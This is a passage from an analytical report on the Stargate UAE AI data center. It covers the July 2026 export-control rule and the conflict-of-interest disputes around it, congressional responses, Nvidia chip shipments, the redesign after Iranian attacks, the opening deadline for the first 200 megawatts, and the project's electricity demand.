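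The July 2026 rule renewed the dispute, partly because in it BIS promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX. In *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), issued on 10 July, Warren called the decision corrupt and demanded testimony from Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. She said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal.

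The White House says there is no conflict of interest because Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trump has also said he did not know about the deal when it was signed, according to The Defiant. The trust is a weak defense because Trump can still gain from the assets, and the people managing them are members of the family that made the deal.

A conflict of interest still does not prove that money changed the policy. The rule contains no evidence that World Liberty influenced Commerce, as CNBC's report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes, but this proves little because officials would be unlikely to record such influence in a regulation. The administration also had other motives. Commerce cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war against Iran. The order of events is consistent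 with Warren's account, but also with a government that wanted Emirati investment and military help.

Some of the Democrats' claims are overstated. In *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026), Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks say Trump approved 500,000 chips for the UAE in May 2025, including 100,000 for G42. Those figures come from the leaked draft, and Commerce approved far fewer chips for G42 that November.

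### What Congress did after July 2026

When Kessler testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, Kamlager-Dove asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or Trump's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not say whether Lutnick had. On 19 August, she and Meeks asked Lutnick the same question and requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion.

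Democrats were the minority in both chambers, so they could write letters but could not schedule hearings or force votes on their own. In February Warren had urged the Senate to pass S. Res. 598, a resolution to condemn the UAE chip sales and call for their reversal. It would have expressed the Senate's opinion but would not have stopped any shipment.

Republicans became much more active in November because of a scandal about China. It concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it "just the tip of the iceberg" and said he had long warned about smuggling and remote access, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026).

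At Huang's hearing on 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. No one audibly opposed it (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). The 17 December hearing will mainly be about Nvidia and China, but Democrats could use it to ask their unanswered questions about the UAE.

The same day, Scott agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed them by 5 December. Faisal's summary suggests that two could affect Stargate UAE:

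- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It also targets remote access by Chinese companies and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.

Much depends on whether the definition of a country of concern includes the UAE. If it does, deliveries could stop altogether, because GB300 is a Blackwell-class product. Warren's July statement uses the phrase for the UAE when it describes related bills, but a law aimed mainly at China might well leave out a country that BIS has just promoted. The 30-day review would have little effect on Stargate UAE at first, since its partners do not currently need licenses that Congress could block. Location tracking would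 affect the project more directly, because it would apply to the chips whether or not the exporter needed a license.

### What the United States got in return

In Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that the United States received very little in return for the July 2026 rule. They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. In their view, Washington gave away control over computing power, which could become one of its most valuable geopolitical assets.

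The administration's supporters can cite the matching investments and G42's possible move to American ownership. But the UAE had already promised the investments in May 2025. American ownership would be a substantial concession, and the three writers acknowledge that it would give Washington more oversight. However, G42 had not completed the change by early December 2026, and BIS had already granted the access.

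The writers also think a change of leadership in Washington could put the UAE's new status at risk. BIS created the approved-entity list by regulation, so a later administration could withdraw it the same way, without a vote in Congress.

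## What had been delivered by December 2026?

By 5 December 2026, at least one shipment of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE, and G42 was building the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. No one had publicly confirmed that any GB300 systems had arrived at the site, or that the first 200 megawatts, due in 2026, had opened.

### Construction and the wait for chips

G42 started building the 1-gigawatt data center before Nvidia had permission to ship it any GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the ceremony of 15 May 2025 as the groundbreaking, but Washington did not approve G42's chip purchases until November 2025. In the meantime, G42 could put up buildings and buy cooling equipment.

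Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is developing the site. Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* reports that a G42 spokesperson confirmed that work on the first 200 megawatts was progressing rapidly. This is evidence of construction, but not that any chips had been delivered, since chips are normally installed after the halls have power and cooling.

The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $30 billion. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release, gives the partners' figure as up to $10 billion. Even if the buildings cost nothing, $10 billion would leave about $20,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 chips that a gigawatt can run, so it probably excludes much of the hardware.

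In January 2026 G42 said that chips would come within months. It had a permission by then but apparently no shipment.

### The May 2026 shipment

The first reported shipment arrived on 8 May 2026, more than five months after G42's authorization and almost a year after the partners announced the cluster. Essaid (2026), in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, called it the UAE's first shipment of Nvidia's advanced chips. "First" presumably means first under the new partnership, since G42 had already obtained licenses for Nvidia chips during the Biden administration.

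Essaid's article does not give the chips' model, number, recipient or destination. The other evidence on the destination is mixed. On 9 May, Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* (2026) reported that the UAE had just announced that the campus would soon come online, with thousands of new chips. The announcement came within about a day of the delivery, which suggests that the chips were for the campus.

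But Essaid describes the shipment as part of a wider effort to build "sovereign AI", meaning systems that keep sensitive data under national control. The article's example is a separate agreement that Nvidia and Aleria, an Abu Dhabi AI company, finalized in March 2026. It covers Blackwell Ultra chips, the GPUs used in the GB300. So even if the shipment contained GB300s, they may not have been bound for Stargate UAE. At least some of the chips seem likely to have been going there, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

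The shipment does show that somebody had used a license, since BIS still required one in May 2026.

### Other Nvidia chips in the UAE

Other projects' chips are easy to mistake for Stargate UAE's, because some of these projects have the same backers and buy the same products. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and International Holding Company, whose affiliates include Aleria.

In August 2026, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Aleria was expanding its computing capacity. If all 16,000 chips were GB300s, they would fill about 220 racks and draw about 31 megawatts, roughly a sixth of what Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts can hold. But the expansion includes systems from Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and a new data center in the United States, so Aleria may have fewer than 16,000 GB300s in the UAE. A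 month earlier, Innovation City had launched a data center with Nvidia's B200, an earlier Blackwell GPU, according to CairoScene's *Innovation City Launches UAE's First Sovereign AI Data Centre* (2026).

Microsoft and Core42 each have their own computing capacity in the UAE. G42 was free to send some of its authorized chips to Core42's other sites. A count of all the Nvidia chips in the country, or even of all G42's purchases, could therefore overstate what the Stargate UAE cluster had received.

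The IT Business Net press release of 17 November 2026 could also be misread as reporting an installation. It describes the Stargate site as "fitted with" roughly 100,000 GB300 chips, but that number matches the estimate Reuters derived from the site's power in May 2025, and the release describes the same 200 megawatts as "supposed to be live this year".

### The Iranian attacks and the redesign

War broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel in February 2026, while G42 was still waiting for chips. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. A similar attack on Stargate UAE could presumably keep it offline for months.

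In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had already targeted it. Reuters reported no damage to the Stargate site.

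The attacks changed the plans for the wider campus. On 11 September Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt project. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering underground halls, and for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, sites in the mountains of the north and northeast, well away from the present site. The sources also described interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

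Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, had already said in May that the company had considered building one center but now had to distribute it, "especially for security reasons", according to Essaid.

Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes might affect costs and timelines. Two of its sources expected the first phase to go ahead as planned, with some modifications against air attack, and the rest to go to several locations. The report uses "first phase" to mean the entire 1-gigawatt cluster. If the sources meant the same, Stargate UAE would stay near the air base and only the other 4 gigawatts of the campus would go elsewhere. If they meant just the first 200 megawatts, most of Stargate UAE could move as well. In both cases, they expected the first 200 megawatts to stay in place.

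G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's specifics. This is consistent with what the sources said, because G42 could keep the first buildings on schedule while the government reconsidered everything after them. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions.

### The deadline for the first 200 megawatts

The partners have kept to 2026 as the opening year, but the reported quarter has moved. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* gave the third quarter. The article is undated, but it mentions US approval of chip exports to G42, so it probably appeared after November 2025. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported only that the first phase should be operational by the end of the year.

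In September, Khazna still planned to bring the first 200 megawatts into operation in the fourth quarter, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in Arabic by the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. Khazna also said it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence because of the fighting.

The evidence that the project missed a third-quarter target is thin. It consists of a single undated article, and Khazna presented the fourth quarter as its existing plan. If the third quarter was ever an official target, the project slipped by at least a few weeks. The war is a possible cause, since the companies building the campus had to take measures to protect their workers at its height.

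In mid-October, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's AI plans in the Middle East "have not changed" despite the conflict (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Her statement is consistent with Khazna's schedule but much less specific, since she was talking about the whole region and Khazna had committed to a capacity and a quarter. Nvidia's plan to supply chips could also stay the same even if the buildings moved or opened late.

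On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to begin operating in 2026 but had given no specific date. The article seems to draw on G42's existing project announcement, so it adds little to what Khazna had said. Khazna's statement, reported on 5 September, remains the latest official statement that specifies a quarter.

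On 18 November, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) still said that Nvidia "will supply" the GB300s. The future tense is weak evidence that the systems had not been delivered, because reporters often reuse the wording of an original announcement. But a journalist who knew of an installed cluster would probably have mentioned it.

Hancock wrote after reports that Jensen Huang would step down. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the critics who had written in Just Security, told her he assumed Nvidia would honor its existing contracts in the Gulf, probably with more checks on who used the chips. Huang was still president and chief executive on 30 November, when Nvidia said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after shipment. A published count from an inspection in Abu Dhabi would show how many GB300s are there.

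Khazna had until 31 December to meet its target. الاقتصادية reported that the campus had dropped the name Stargate for its first phase, so an opening announcement might not use it. An announcement also might not mean that any chips are running. Khazna is responsible for the campus's infrastructure and could reasonably call its part operational once the halls have power and cooling. OpenAI and Oracle could use the halls only after more than a thousand racks had been installed, connected and tested.

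Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, told Bloomberg that Gulf megaprojects could become high-tech real estate without servers if Western cloud companies did not make long-term commitments and the projects' compliance with American rules stayed unclear.

### How much electricity the project needs

The first 200 megawatts should put little strain on the UAE's power system, but the full campus would need a large share of it. IT Business Net's press release estimates annual consumption from the announced capacities, assuming a power usage effectiveness of 1.18 for a modern data center in the desert. This means the whole site uses 1.18 times the power that reaches its computers, so 200 megawatts of computers would need about 236 megawatts in total, or about 2.1 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) a year. The UAE used 173 terawatt-hours in 2025.

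| Part of the project | Share of UAE demand in 2025 | Terawatt-hours a year at full load | Power for the whole site (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 1.2% | 2.1 | 236 |
| All of Stargate UAE (1 gigawatt of computers) | 6.0% | 10.3 | 1,180 |
| Full campus (5 gigawatts of computers) | 29.9% | 51.7 | 5,900 |

These figures are upper limits, because computing clusters do not run at full load all year. At 70% of full load, Stargate UAE would use 7.2 terawatt-hours. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full campus's use at up to a quarter of current demand, which matches the table's last row at about 84% of full load.

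The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that the UAE's data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and in March 2026 it forecast just over 6 for 2030. That growth would cover little more than the first 200 megawatts, but G42 expects to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, according to UAE Preferred. According to the press release, Wood Mackenzie based its forecast on ordinary rented data center space, which would leave out a project like this one. Or Wood Mackenzie may have expected little of the campus to be running by 2030.

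G42 plans to power the campus with nuclear, solar and natural gas, according to EconoTimes. A mix makes sense for computers that run day and night, because nuclear plants produce steadily, solar farms produce only in daylight, and gas plants can raise their output on August nights, when air conditioning pushes up demand. But the article does not identify a power station, a supply contract or the capacity expected from each source, so it does not show that anyone has built or contracted the supply.

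The existing grid could plausibly carry the first 200 megawatts, since 236 megawatts is about 1% of the country's average load of roughly 20 gigawatts. The local connection also has to be ready, which national figures cannot show. The full campus would add almost 6 gigawatts and would almost certainly require new power plants. Splitting it across several sites would avoid concentrating that load, but each new site would need its own grid connection and backup power.
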